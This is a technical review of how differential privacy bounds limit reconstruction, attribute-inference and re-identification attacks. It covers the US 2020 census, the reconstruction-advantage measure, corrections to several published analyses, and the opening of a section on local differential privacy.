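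The attack by Cairney-Leeming and colleagues relies on the fact that, at the best-fitting weights, the gradients of all records and of the term that keeps the weights small add up to zero. Balle and colleagues had already exploited this for models without noise. An informed attacker can compute every part of the sum except the target's gradient, which must be the negative of the rest. In linear regression, that gradient is a multiple of the target image. With noisy weights, the calculation returns a noisy version of the image, and Cairney-Leeming and colleagues calculated how much noise it contains.

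For data with d dimensions and suitable training settings, the attack recovers the image accurately when ρ is much larger than d. The paper also proves a lower bound on the mean squared error of any attack on any ρ-zCDP mechanism. This bound rules out accurate reconstruction when ρ is much smaller than d and the attacker's initial uncertainty is spread over all d dimensions. In tests on ImageNet photographs of elephants and pandas at several resolutions, ρ and d affected the error almost entirely through the ratio ρ/d.

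A threshold of ρ = d is an extremely weak guarantee by ordinary standards. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard conversion gives an ε of roughly 970 for an MNIST digit and 3,450 for a CIFAR-10 image. Both values fall within the ranges where Hayes and colleagues' search without a shortlist began to work. The mechanisms differ, so the agreement is only suggestive, but it supports Balle and colleagues' view that large values of ε can protect a whole image from an attacker who knows little about it.

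Counting pixels overstates this protection, though. If the images lie in a known subspace with s dimensions, the threshold drops from d to s, and photographs have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels. In the extreme case, the attacker knows everything except which of two diagnoses a patient has, and even a single-digit ε can fail to hide the diagnosis.

The reconstructor network of 2022 fails at any practical ε against neural networks trained with DP-SGD and released only as final weights. The bound allows far more success, and this gap remains open. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues leave private gradient descent and models beyond linear regression for future work.

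## One bound for re-identification, attributes and records, applied to the US census

The limit 1 − f(κ) also applies to records other than photographs and mechanisms other than DP-SGD. Kulynych and colleagues showed that it covers re-identification, attribute inference and reconstruction, which people usually analyse with separate formulas.

Re-identification means linking data to a particular person. Kulynych and colleagues model it through a necessary step called singling out, in which the attacker produces a description that fits exactly one person in the dataset, such as a Colombian woman over 60 who speaks fluent Mandarin. An informed attacker has everyone else's records and could cheat by describing the target as anyone who is not on the list. The definition therefore only admits descriptions that fit none of the known records and that would fit a record drawn from the prior with probability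 at most w. A blind guess then succeeds with probability at most w. (Attackers who try to single someone out without knowing the other records come up in a later section.)

For attribute inference, the baseline κ is the prior probability of the most likely value. For reconstruction, it is the success rate of the best fixed guess, as before. In all three cases,

success ≤ 1 − f(κ).

### Deriving the bound

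The proof generalises the argument for the blow-up function and takes three steps. For example, suppose a patient has diabetes, HIV or hepatitis with prior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the hospital's mechanism has μ = 1. Suppose also that when her record is missing from the data, an attack outputs diabetes 60% of the time, HIV 30% and hepatitis 10%.

1. Limit the attack's success against each possible target z separately. If the attack succeeds with probability κ_z without z's record, f-DP limits its success with the record to 1 − f(κ_z). In the example, the limits are 90% for diabetes, 68% for HIV and 39% for hepatitis, which average 73% over the prior.
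2. Move the average inside the curve, which can only raise the limit because 1 − f is concave. The average κ_z here is 41%, and the limit rises to 78%.
3. Replace the average κ_z with κ, the success rate of the best blind guess, which is at least as large. Here κ is 50% and the limit is 84%.

The final limit is 11 percentage points higher than the average in step 1, but it holds for every attack and requires only f and κ. The proof works under both adjacency definitions. Under substitute adjacency, the comparison dataset contains an arbitrary record in place of the target's, and f must be the curve for that adjacency.

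To see how much the full curve helps, take μ = 1 again and an attacker with ten equally likely candidates. The corresponding ε is about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The early bound κe^ε comes to about 8, which is useless as a limit on a probability (and it does not strictly apply to Gaussian noise anyway). Deriving f from that single (ε, δ) pair gives a limit of 99%. The formula for ρ-zCDP, with ρ = μ²/2 = 0.5, gives 52%. The Gaussian curve itself gives

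1 − f(0.1) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.1) + 1) ≈ 39%.

The attacker's gain over the baseline κ can be bounded even when κ is unknown. The gain is at most 1 − f(κ) − κ, and the largest value of this expression over all κ is the mechanism's total variation. No attacker can therefore beat the best blind guess by more than the total variation, whatever the prior. For μ = 1, the total variation is 38 percentage points, and the bound reaches this maximum at a baseline of about 31%. Standard privacy accounting software can calculate the total variation, because it equals δ at ε = 0.

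### When an attack reaches the bound

Kulynych and colleagues conjecture that the bound is exact in the most general case, meaning that some non-trivial mechanism and attacker reach it. They leave the proof to future work, but a small example is enough to prove the conjecture.

Suppose a mechanism publishes a sum plus noise drawn from N(0, 1). The target contributes either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the attacker knows everything else. Subtracting the known contributions leaves a draw from N(1, 1) or N(−1, 1). The best attack guesses that the target's contribution has the same sign as the draw, and it succeeds with probability Φ(1), or 84.1%. Adding or removing the target's record shifts the sum by 1, so μ = 1 under add/remove adjacency. The bound at κ = ½ is therefore Φ(0 + 1), which equals the attack's success probability. This example is the one-dimensional version of the two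 opposite gradients in the previous section.

In one-bit randomised response, a person reports their true bit with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite bit otherwise. At ε = 1 under substitute adjacency, the report is true 73.1% of the time. If both values are equally likely beforehand, the attacker's best guess is the reported bit. The bound on the attacker's success rate is 1 − ½e⁻¹, or 81.6%, so it is loose here.

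The difference comes from the comparison dataset. In the Gaussian example, this dataset lacks the target's record and its sum lies midway between the two possible sums, so the attack gains equally on both candidates. In randomised response under substitute adjacency, the comparison dataset needs a stand-in record whose bit is either 0 or 1. If that bit is 0 and the target's bit is also 0, the two datasets are identical and the attack's success cannot change, but the bound still allows for a gain on both values.

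For the same reason, substitute adjacency makes the bound loose in the Gaussian example. Swapping +1 for −1 shifts the sum by 2, so μ = 2 and the bound rises to 97.7%, but the best attack still succeeds only 84.1% of the time. An analyst who knows both curves can compute the bound from each and use the lower one.

The bound can be exact even with a longer list of candidates. For example, a mechanism could publish a uniformly random digit unless the dataset contains exactly one record, in which case it publishes that person's digit with probability 27.2% and each of the other nine with probability 8.1%. This satisfies ε = 1 under add/remove adjacency. If all ten digits are equally likely beforehand, an attacker who guesses the published digit is right 27.2% of the time, which equals the bound. With Gaussian noise at μ = 1 and ten candidates whose contributions are at right angles to each other,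 the best attack succeeds about 34% of the time, below the bound of 39% calculated above.

Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, rederived the bound as part of a broader theory about the highest average that a quantity between 0 and 1 can have under one distribution, given its average under another. They describe the bound on attacks as empirically the tightest known in many settings, but they give no attack that reaches it, so their work does not address the conjecture.

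The bound loses accuracy in the steps after f-DP is applied to a single target, and because the attacker can name only one candidate. Kulynych and Asoodeh show that, for any pair of distributions, a likelihood-ratio test reaches the highest possible average exactly, so applying f-DP to a single target loses no accuracy if the datasets in question are the mechanism's worst case.

### A sharper bound for attributes with two values

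For attributes that can take only two values, Kulynych and colleagues prove a stronger result under substitute adjacency. It compares the two possible datasets directly, with no stand-in. Let π be the prior probability that the attribute is 1, and let α be the probability that the attacker answers 1 when the truth is 0. The attacker must then answer 0 when the truth is 1 with probability at least f(α), so

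success ≤ 1 − min over α of [(1 − π)α + π·f(α)].

This gives 73.1% for randomised response and 84.1% for the Gaussian example with μ = 2, so it is exact for both.

The two bounds differ most when the attacker is already fairly sure of the answer. Suppose an employer is 90% sure that a patient has diabetes rather than HIV, and the hospital's model has μ = 1 under substitute adjacency. The general bound allows the employer to be right up to 98.9% of the time. The sharper bound allows 90.1%, barely above the 90% achievable without the model. The employer should guess HIV only if the model is at least nine times as probable under HIV as under diabetes. At μ = 1, this happens less than 5% of the time even when the patient has HIV.

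### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau publishes counts of people by characteristics such as age, sex and race, for areas from the whole country down to single blocks. It adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census because attackers can use exact counts to reconstruct and re-identify individual records. Its software adds integer-valued Gaussian noise to the counts, then adjusts them so they are non-negative and agree across geographic levels. These adjustments use the noisy counts, so they do not weaken the guarantee for the characteristics it covers.

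Kulynych and colleagues analysed the state-level counts, which have ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. They calculated how far an attacker's success rate could exceed that of the best blind guess, using the baseline rate that makes the difference largest. The result is more than 99 percentage points with a standard calculation from the (ε, δ) pair, 73 with Balle and colleagues' bound from Rényi differential privacy, and 52 with the new bound.

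The amount of noise is the same for all three figures, which are consistent with ρ ≈ 1 (μ ≈ 1.41 for Gaussian noise). Kulynych and colleagues repeated the comparison for all eight geographic levels, and their limit was up to 33% lower than the one from zCDP.

The 52 points come from an earlier calculation of the census's trade-off curve. According to *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (Su, Su and Wang, 2026), that calculation used add/remove adjacency, although the Bureau uses substitute adjacency, and assumed equal noise in all the counts it combined. The unified bound works with a curve for either adjacency, so the choice of adjacency need not invalidate the result, but the equal-noise assumption makes the 52 points an approximation.

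Su and colleagues removed both simplifications for the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, one of the main census products. They found that the Bureau could have reduced the variance of the noise by 15% to 25% and still met the same privacy guarantee. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) reports that the earlier calculation had already lowered ε for the national counts from 2.63 to 2.32 at δ = 10⁻¹¹ without any change to the noise.

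Anyone can download the counts for every level, not just the states, and the privacy losses add up. For the whole redistricting file, the Bureau announced ε = 19.61. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is the sum of two rounded values, 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. Combining the two guarantees before converting them gives ε = 17.44 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Either total, 19.61 or 17.44, would allow a membership attacker to be right almost every time.

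The underlying guarantee, ρ ≈ 2.63, is considerably stronger than those values of ε suggest. Terada and colleagues calculated the highest true positive rate it allows at several false positive rates. In the unified bound, κ replaces the false positive rate, so the same numbers also limit attribute inference and reconstruction.

| False positive rate, or baseline κ | Limit from ε = 17.44, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Limit from ρ-zCDP | Gaussian approximation |
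|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | above 99.99% | 69.8% | 48.7% |
| 5% | above 99.99% | 94.7% | 74.2% |
| 10% | above 99.99% | 96.2% | 84.4% |

The last column treats the integer-valued noise as continuous, and nobody has proved that this gives a valid limit for the redistricting file. However, Terada and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of the actual noise that agreed with these figures to two decimal places. It used a million samples for each of the two hypotheses.

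Under this approximation, μ is about 2.29, and the largest possible gain over a blind guess is about 75 points. Under the sharper bound, an attacker choosing between two equally likely values of an attribute, such as whether someone is Hispanic, could be right at most 87% of the time. Terada and colleagues conclude that people should not judge the census mainly by the figure 19.61. They are right, but 87% is still a weak limit when a blind guess is right 50% of the time. The limit assumes the worst possible target and an attacker who knows every other record in the country, so real attackers should do much worse.

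The Bureau also published some numbers without noise: the population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and types of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and dormitories. The guarantee applies only to comparisons between datasets that agree on these numbers. An attacker who knows every other resident of a state can subtract them from its population and learn with certainty whether the target lives there. The noise still limits what this attacker can learn about the target's race or age. The attacker is then in the same position as one who knows that the hospital patient is in the dataset but doesn't know the diagnosis.

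### Less noise for the same limit

A tighter upper bound on risk also lets developers add less noise. Kulynych and colleagues demonstrated this by using DP-SGD to fine-tune the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to classify the sentiment of short texts as positive or negative. They used five noise levels, with ε between 1.45 and 3.95 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They required that no attacker's chance of reconstructing a training example exceed the baseline by more than 15 percentage points, whatever the baseline.

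Under the Rényi bound, meeting this limit required so much noise that the model's accuracy fell to 52%, barely better than choosing a label at random. Under the unified bound, about 20% less noise was enough, and accuracy was 70%. Both models meet the same limit on risk, but the more accurate one leaks more because it has less noise. The Rényi bound overestimates the leakage of both, so a developer who relied on it would unnecessarily reject the more accurate model.

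The improvement was smaller for image classification, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 65% to 68% with a limit of 25 points. Kulynych and colleagues also simulated a system that answers statistical questions about a dataset, adding enough noise to each answer to give ε = 0.2. For an attacker with a baseline of 10% and a permitted gain of 20 points, the system could answer 15 questions under the new analysis and 5 under the standard one.

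These comparisons are of theoretical limits. Kulynych and colleagues did not attack the models, so the actual risk could be well below the limit in every case. The limits also apply to one training example at a time, so someone who contributes several examples has less protection.

### How the choice of baseline changes the result

Kulynych and colleagues also give a much more reassuring figure for the state-level census data. They state that an attacker trying to infer whether someone has a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people gains less than 0.001 percentage points.

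To check this figure, we need the baseline κ, which under their definition is the success rate of the best blind guess. That guess is "healthy", which is right 99.99% of the time. With κ = 0.9999, the general bound on the gain is about 0.01 percentage points, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. If we instead use the prevalence as the baseline, κ is 0.0001 and the bound is about 1.05 percentage points. Neither result matches the published figure.

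The sharper bound for two-valued attributes does support the published claim. This bound requires the curve for substitute adjacency, where μ is at most twice its add/remove value, or about 2.83 here. Even then, the gain is only about 0.0002 points. The claim is therefore correct if the noise is close to Gaussian with μ ≈ 1.41, although the general formula does not establish it.

The table shows the general bound for μ = 1.41 at different baselines.

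| Baseline κ | Limit on success | Largest gain, in points | Largest ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.06% | 1.05 | 106 |
| 10% | 55% | 45 | 5.5 |
| 24% | 76% | 52 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 92% | 42 | 1.8 |
| 99.99% | almost 100% | 0.01 | 1.0001 |

The attacker's gain is small when the baseline success rate is close to either 0% or 100%. An attacker who starts at 99.99% has almost no room to improve, while one who starts at 0.01% can become a hundred times more successful and still gain only about one percentage point. A baseline of 0.01% would suit a different question, such as which of 10,000 equally likely values a record contains.

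Neither figure describes the risk to someone who has the disease. If the version of the data in which she is ill and the version in which she is healthy are as easy to tell apart as μ = 1.41 allows, an insurer could use a test that flags 18% of people with the disease and 1% of healthy people. The probability that a flagged person is ill would rise from 0.01% to about 0.18%, an 18-fold increase that might be enough for the insurer to raise her premium. Yet the attack would show no gain in overall accuracy, because wrongly flagging 1% of healthy people would make the insurer less accurate than always answering "healthy".

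Organisations can exploit this when they report risk. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a baseline that is too low can make a release look safer than it is, and the table shows that a baseline that is too high can do the same. Their paper describes two kinds of attacker who might want to learn someone's HIV status. A "marketer" targets nobody in particular and guesses from the prevalence in the general population, while a "journalist" first looks up public information about one person.

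Suppose 1% of the population has some condition, but 30% of people with the target's age and background have it. The marketer's best guess is right 99% of the time, so the largest possible gain is 1 point. The journalist's best guess is right 70% of the time, and at μ = 1.41 the general bound allows a gain of 27 points. An organisation could publish only the first figure, even though both describe the same release.

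The total variation limit, 52 points in this case, prevents this because it does not depend on a baseline. It is far too pessimistic for many attackers, but Kulynych and colleagues consider it more appropriate for high-risk releases, such as models that anyone can download. They say an organisation reporting risk at a specific baseline should justify that baseline and show that it represents a realistic threat. For attribute inference, that requires estimating how well someone could guess the hidden value from what they already know about the target.

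## Attackers who already know something about the target

An attacker who already knows more about a target, for example their age, postcode and smoking habits, can impute the rest of the record more accurately. Imputation works just as well on people whose records were never used, so an auditor who counts imputation as leakage will overstate how much a mechanism reveals about the records it used.

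### How much of attribute inference is imputation

Early papers on attribute inference reported successful attacks without distinguishing between what the attacker learned from the model and what the target's other attributes already implied. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, made that distinction using 1.7 million US census records and 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals. They trained two small neural networks, each on 50,000 records from one dataset. The census model predicts whether someone earns more than $90,000 a year, and the hospital model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had.

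The attacker knows everything about a training record except one attribute. The basic attack queries the model with each possible value of that attribute and keeps the value that makes the model most confident in the correct prediction. A stronger version multiplies that confidence by the probability of the value given the other attributes. For comparison, Jayaraman and Evans trained a separate network to predict the missing value from the other attributes, without access to the model under attack. The table shows how often each method was right.

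| Method | Gender, census | Race, census | Gender, hospital | Ethnicity, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation without the model | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Model's confidence alone | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| Model's confidence and imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

Guessing from the model's confidence usually worked less well than guessing the most common value. Combining the model's confidence with imputation gained only one to five points over imputation alone.

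Attackers who could inspect the model's internals did better in some cases. Jayaraman and Evans found the ten neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with a patient being Hispanic, and used them to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from a population that was 28% Hispanic. An attacker with 5,000 similar records picked correctly 64% of the time using the neurons and 62% using imputation. With only 50 records, these rates fell to 50% and 24%. The model was therefore most useful to an attacker who knew little about the population. Training it with differential privacy did not remove the risk.

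People disagree about whether to call this a privacy violation. Jayaraman and Evans cite Graham Cormode's argument that a model violates privacy whenever it lets someone infer personal facts more accurately, regardless of whose records trained it. The Hispanic patients in this example might well agree. But none of them could have prevented the inference by withholding their own record, and a model that revealed no population patterns would be useless. Differential privacy limits only what depends on the individual's record, so an audit of the guarantee has to isolate that part. Jayaraman and Evans instead compare an attacker who has the model with one who doesn't, which also measures what the attacker learns from population patterns.

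### Reconstruction advantage

Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy*, propose a measure of how much the target's record contributes to an attack's success. They run the same attack on two models, one trained with that record and the other with a stand-in drawn from the same population. The attacker has the same target and side knowledge both times. The difference between the two success rates is the reconstruction advantage, or RAD.

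Let D⁻ be the records the attacker knows, Z₁ the target's record and Z₀ the stand-in, with Z₀ and Z₁ drawn independently from the prior π. The side knowledge a(Z₁) could be the public columns of a patient's record, the label of an image or even the whole record. For an attack A,

RAD = P[A(M(D⁻ + Z₁), a(Z₁)) ≈ Z₁] − P[A(M(D⁻ + Z₀), a(Z₁)) ≈ Z₁],

where ≈ means that the error is at most η. An attack that ignores the model succeeds equally often in both cases, so its RAD is zero however accurate it is. For attribute inference, RAD is the advantage defined by Yeom and colleagues. For membership inference, where the attacker holds the whole record, it is close to the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

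The stand-in is identical to the target's record with probability κπ, the chance of drawing the same record twice. This equals the sum of the squared prior probabilities. It is 1/8 for eight equally likely records and zero for continuous data. RAD cannot exceed 1 − κπ, because replacing a record with an identical one changes nothing.

The main theorem holds for every attack and every kind of side knowledge:

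RAD ≤ TV · (1 − κπ),

where TV is the mechanism's total variation under substitute adjacency. To prove it, fix a target z₁ and a stand-in z₀. The side knowledge a(z₁) is then fixed too, so the attack is just a procedure applied to the mechanism's output, and "the attack recovers z₁" is an event whose probability depends on that output. The two datasets differ in one record, so the event's probability can differ between them by at most TV. If z₀ and z₁ are identical, it does not differ at all. Averaging over all pairs gives TV times the probability that the two records differ.

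The theorem also bounds the attacker's raw success rate. An informed attacker who knows the prior learns nothing about the target from a model trained on an independent stand-in, and so cannot beat the best blind guess. When the model is trained on the real record, the success rate is therefore at most the baseline, given the side knowledge, plus TV · (1 − κπ). For one-bit randomised response at ε = 1 with equally likely bits, this bound is 50% + 46.2%/2 = 73.1%, which the best attacker achieves exactly. The general bound 1 − f(κ) gave 81.6% for the same mechanism.

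### The exact limit and the best attack

The total variation bound can be far too high when the attacker has little side knowledge. Suppose a mechanism releases a number with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation equals the number's sensitivity, and the target's contribution is one of eleven evenly spaced, equally likely values. The bound allows a RAD of 35 points. However, an attacker with no side knowledge has to choose among values that mostly lie close together, and Guerra-Balboa and colleagues' formula for this case gives at most 3.6 points.

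That formula comes from a second theorem, which gives the exact maximum when the mechanism and the type of side knowledge are known. Let p(θ | z) be the probability of output θ when the last record is z, and let p(θ) be its average over the population. The difference

w(θ, z) = p(θ | z) − p(θ)

measures how much more probable the output is with z than with a typical record. RAD is the average of w(θ, z) over all targets and outputs on which the attack succeeds, so the attacker wants to succeed where w is large. But two targets with the same side knowledge x look the same to the attacker, who must therefore choose one guess for each combination of θ and x. The best possible total is

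max RAD = Σ_θ Σ_x max over z′ of Σ π_z · w(θ, z),

where the last sum covers the records z that match the side knowledge x and lie within η of the guess z′. For continuous outputs, an integral replaces the sum over θ.

The formula also gives the optimal attack, which is to pick the guess with the most evidence above the population average, weighted by the prior. When only an exact guess counts, the attacker names the matching candidate z whose probability rises most once the output is seen, because by Bayes' rule π_z · w(θ, z) is proportional to that rise. If every matching candidate has become less probable, the attacker does best by naming a record that cannot be right, which in membership inference means answering "not a member".

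An attack can maximise RAD without being the most accurate. For the employer who is 90% sure that a patient has diabetes rather than HIV, with μ = 1 under substitute adjacency, the attack with the highest RAD guesses HIV whenever the evidence from the model points even slightly to HIV. It is right only 69% of the time, but its RAD is 6.9 points, the most the total variation bound allows. The most accurate attack is right 90.1% of the time and has a RAD of 0.7 points. The employer would use the most accurate attack to learn the diagnosis, but an auditor trying to detect leakage would use the one with the highest RAD.

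### Experiments that seem to contradict the older bound

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues compared RAD with reconstruction robustness (ReRo), the older measure by Balle and colleagues. They first ran a pure imputation attack on data from the same two sources that Jayaraman and Evans used. The attacker trained a classifier on 49,000 known records and used it to predict the race or ethnicity of 1,000 other people from their public attributes, without looking at any private model. The attack scored 0.81 on the census data and 0.73 on the hospital data under ReRo, but 0 on both under RAD.

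The zeros follow from RAD's definition, so this experiment illustrates RAD but doesn't test it. The ReRo scores are success rates, and they are close to the 78% and 72% that Jayaraman and Evans got by always guessing the most common value. They would suggest a serious leak only if one ignored the baseline, which Balle and colleagues include in their framework.

The second experiment is a stronger challenge. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues trained models on MNIST digits with full-batch DP-SGD for 100 steps, following the set-up of Hayes and colleagues. The attacker knew 999 of the 1,000 training images, saw every noisy gradient, and knew that the remaining image was one of eight equally likely candidates. In one version, the attacker knew nothing else. In another, the attacker also knew which digit the target image showed. In a third, the attacker had the target image itself and only had to detect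 whether the model had been trained on it.

Without side knowledge, the attack's success stayed below the published ReRo bound, 1 − f(κ) with κ = 1/8, which is about 41% at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Success exceeded the bound when the attacker knew the label or had the whole image. With the whole image, it was above 60% even at ε ≤ 4. RAD stayed below its own plotted limits in every version. Results were similar on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing photographs.

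Guerra-Balboa and colleagues say that these attacks violate the ReRo bounds and conclude that ReRo is an unreliable measure of resistance to attack. They point out that Balle and colleagues define an attack as a function of the model alone, and that the proofs rely on this definition. An attacker who knows that the target's surname is Smith has learned less than one who knows that it is Sainthorpe-Burton, and a single baseline for all targets cannot reflect this difference.

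### What the violation amounts to

An attacker who already has the whole image can "reconstruct" it with certainty by outputting the copy they have. This works against every mechanism, including one that publishes nothing, so no theorem about differential privacy could rule it out. The comparison was wrong because it used a baseline of 1/8, which is correct only for an attacker who has just the shortlist.

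Knowing the label raises the baseline too. With m equally likely candidates and k different labels among them, an attacker who ignores the model and picks any candidate with the right label succeeds k/m of the time on average. Eight randomly chosen digits have 5.7 different labels on average, so this baseline is about 71%, which is already above the 41% bound at ε = 4.

The bound holds again if it uses the prior that the attacker actually has. Suppose the attacker learns that a(Z) = x.

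1. Replace the prior π with the conditional prior, which covers only records that match x. Let κ_x be the success rate of the best blind guess under this prior.
2. With x fixed, the attack depends only on the model's output, as the original proof requires. Its success on these targets is at most 1 − f(κ_x).
3. Average over the possible values of x. Because 1 − f is concave,

success ≤ 1 − f(average of κ_x).

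The general lemma by Kulynych and colleagues gives the same result directly, because it covers any measure of success between 0 and 1 that depends on the target and the output, including the success of an attack that also receives a(z). Both their threat model and Balle and colleagues' original definition represent side knowledge through the prior. The MNIST attacks are therefore consistent with the theorem, and show what happens when someone applies it with a prior that leaves out what the attacker knows.

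However, the corrected bound can be weak. If the eight digits have six different labels, the average baseline is 75% and the bound at ε = 4 is about 95%. If the attacker has the whole image, the baseline is 100% and the bound is uninformative. RAD is still informative in that case because it subtracts the attacker's success with a stand-in. It therefore covers membership inference, for which raw reconstruction success is meaningless. For a hidden diagnosis, either approach works as long as the baseline includes the patient's public columns.

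### Is the DP-SGD attack optimal?

The claim that Guerra-Balboa and colleagues make for their attack on DP-SGD is stronger than their derivation supports. The attack scores each candidate z by its total inner product with the noisy gradients, as the attack by Hayes and colleagues does. Let S_z be that total divided by C²σ². If all the clipped gradients have length C, the probability of the observed gradients under z is proportional to e^(S_z). With equally likely candidates, the output is evidence for z when

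e^(S_z) > the average of e^(S_i) over all candidates i.

The paper's attack instead tests whether S_z is greater than the average of the scores S_i. Two steps in the derivation lead to this simpler test, and neither is valid in general. First, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues write p(θ), the probability of the whole training run averaged over candidates, as a product of separate averages, one for each training step. That would be right if training used a freshly drawn candidate at every step, but the same record is present throughout. Second, they replace the logarithm of an average with the average of the logarithms and treat the two conditions as equivalent. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the average is at least as large, so their condition is easier to meet than the correct one.

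For example, suppose the target has a score of 1, another candidate has a score of 4 and the remaining six have scores of 0. The target's score is above the average of 0.625, so the paper's attack counts the output as evidence for the target. But the exponentials of the scores average 7.9, and the target's is 2.7. The output is evidence against the target because it strongly favors the candidate with a score of 4.

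The mistake does not affect attackers without side knowledge, because they only need the candidate with the highest score, whose probability is never below the average. For equally long gradients and equally likely candidates, the paper therefore proves that the attack by Hayes and colleagues is the best possible against full-batch DP-SGD. The simplified test is also exact when there are only two candidates. But with eight candidates and a known label or image, the attack sometimes claims a match when it should not. The general theorem and its optimal attack are still correct. An auditor could apply the correct test with almost no extra computation by averaging exponentials instead of scores. Until someone does, the RAD values measured in these two settings are only the results of one good attack, and the maximum may be higher.

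A separate problem is that the RAD limit plotted for these experiments can be too low. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues define neighbours by substitution, but they calculate the total variation of DP-SGD from μ = √T/σ, which is the add/remove value. The substitution value can be twice as large, as in the earlier example of a target who contributes either +1 or −1. In that example √T/σ is 1, and the best attacker is right 84% of the time, compared with 50% when the mechanism used a stand-in. The RAD is therefore 34 points, but the plotted formula allows only 19. With the substitution value of μ, the limit is 34 points.

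For the eight MNIST candidates at ε = 4, the correction raises the limit from 31 to 56 points. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues conclude that the total variation bound is nearly tight for DP-SGD because their measurements are close to the plotted line, but this closeness may be a coincidence. If the eight gradients were equally long and at right angles to each other, the paper's attack would score about 31 points at ε = 4, which matches the plotted line but is well below the corrected limit. Real MNIST gradients are not exactly at right angles, so this calculation only suggests an explanation. The theorem is unaffected, and the ±1 example shows that some Gaussian mechanisms reach its bound.

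### People whom an average can hide

RAD is an average over targets, so it can be tiny for a mechanism that completely exposes a few people. Suppose a mechanism reveals whether the target has a disease that affects one person in a thousand. An attacker is always right, but RAD is only 0.2 percentage points because the stand-in nearly always has the same value as the target. Dividing by 1 − κπ, an option that Guerra-Balboa and colleagues mention, raises the score to 100%.

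That correction does not always help. Suppose instead that everyone's record is different, and that a mechanism publishes the target's full record if they belong to a group that makes up a thousandth of the population, and nothing otherwise. Then κπ is close to zero, and for an attacker without side knowledge RAD is about 0.1 points with or without the division, even though members of the group have no privacy. The mechanism's total variation is 1, so the theoretical bound reflects the danger, but an auditor who measured only the average RAD would miss it.

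Jayaraman and Evans raised a similar objection to average accuracy. People with a minority value of a sensitive attribute often have the most to lose, and an attacker can harm them by identifying a few with high confidence while learning nothing about everyone else. Their experiment on Hispanic patients therefore counted how many of the attacker's 100 most confident guesses were correct.

An auditor can report RAD for each target separately. The proof of the total variation bound compares fixed pairs of records before taking any average, so each target's gain is also at most TV. The auditor could measure every target's gain and publish the largest, after adjusting for selecting the largest of many noisy estimates.

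Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, propose an alternative definition that addresses another way victims can be overlooked. Suppose each image in a collection is the Mona Lisa with probability one half and a photo of a random citizen otherwise. If success means recovering any image in the collection, an attacker who always answers "the Mona Lisa" is almost certain to succeed. The baseline is then close to 100%, so even an attack that recovers a citizen's photo cannot noticeably exceed it. The problem comes from comparing every attacker with the same best blind guess.

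Cohen and colleagues considered and rejected the remedy of counting only reconstructions that would probably fail on a fresh dataset, because the threshold for "probably" depends on the data. If the Mona Lisa appears in half of all datasets, the allowed chance of success on a fresh dataset has to be below one half to exclude it. But if the attacker has to guess one entry in a list of random bits, every guess has a 50% chance of matching a fresh list, so the same threshold would exclude every attack.

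Their solution is to let each attacker serve as their own baseline. Draw two datasets S and T independently from the same distribution, and run the mechanism on S only. The mechanism is "Narcissus resilient" if, for every attack A and every distribution in a chosen family,

P[A(M(S)) reconstructs part of S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(M(S)) reconstructs part of T] + δ.

The attacker does not know which of the two datasets, S or T, its answer will be checked against, so it must use one strategy for both. Answering "the Mona Lisa" works equally well on both and is not evidence of a leak. A citizen's photo recovered from S would almost never be in T, so if an attack recovers such photos noticeably often, it violates the inequality.

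RAD uses the same idea for a single record. If only the last record varies and ε = 0, Narcissus resiliency means that no attack without side knowledge has a RAD above δ. The factor e^ε matters when success is rare. If an attack recovers a photo from S once in a thousand attempts but matches T only once in a billion, it violates the condition at ordinary values of ε unless δ is about 1/1,000 or more, even though its RAD of 0.1 percentage points might look harmless.

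Narcissus resiliency still averages over datasets, so a large enough δ can hide the exposure of a few people. How well it protects the worst-off person depends on the family of distributions. If the family includes a distribution under which her record has only two possible values, the inequality must also hold for that distribution, and averaging in other people's lower risk cannot hide hers. For RAD, when the true prior is unknown, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues similarly advise assuming that the target's record is one of the two that are easiest to tell apart, each with probability one half.

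## Auditing randomised reports sent from users' devices

In every case so far, an organisation held people's true records and added noise to what it released. Under local differential privacy, nobody has to trust such an organisation, because each person's device randomises its value and sends only the result. The company collecting these reports uses them to estimate population statistics. Google built such a system into Chrome, Microsoft built one into Windows 10, and Apple also uses one.

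ε-local differential privacy requires that no report be more than e^ε times as probable under one true value as under another. This is ordinary differential privacy under substitute adjacency, applied to a dataset with one record. The collector usually knows who sent each report, so there is no membership to infer, and the dataset has no other records that an informed attacker could know. The natural attack is to reconstruct the true value from the report.

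### Three ways to randomise a value

Suppose a phone reports which of eight city districts its owner is in, with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

In generalised randomised response (GRR), the phone sends the true value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + m − 1), where m is the number of possible values, and otherwise sends one of the others at random. With eight districts, it sends the true district 30% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The attacker's best guess is the district in the report.

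GRR works poorly with long lists. With 3,052 possible places and the same ε, the phone would send the true place only 0.1% of the time. The next two mechanisms are better suited to such lists.

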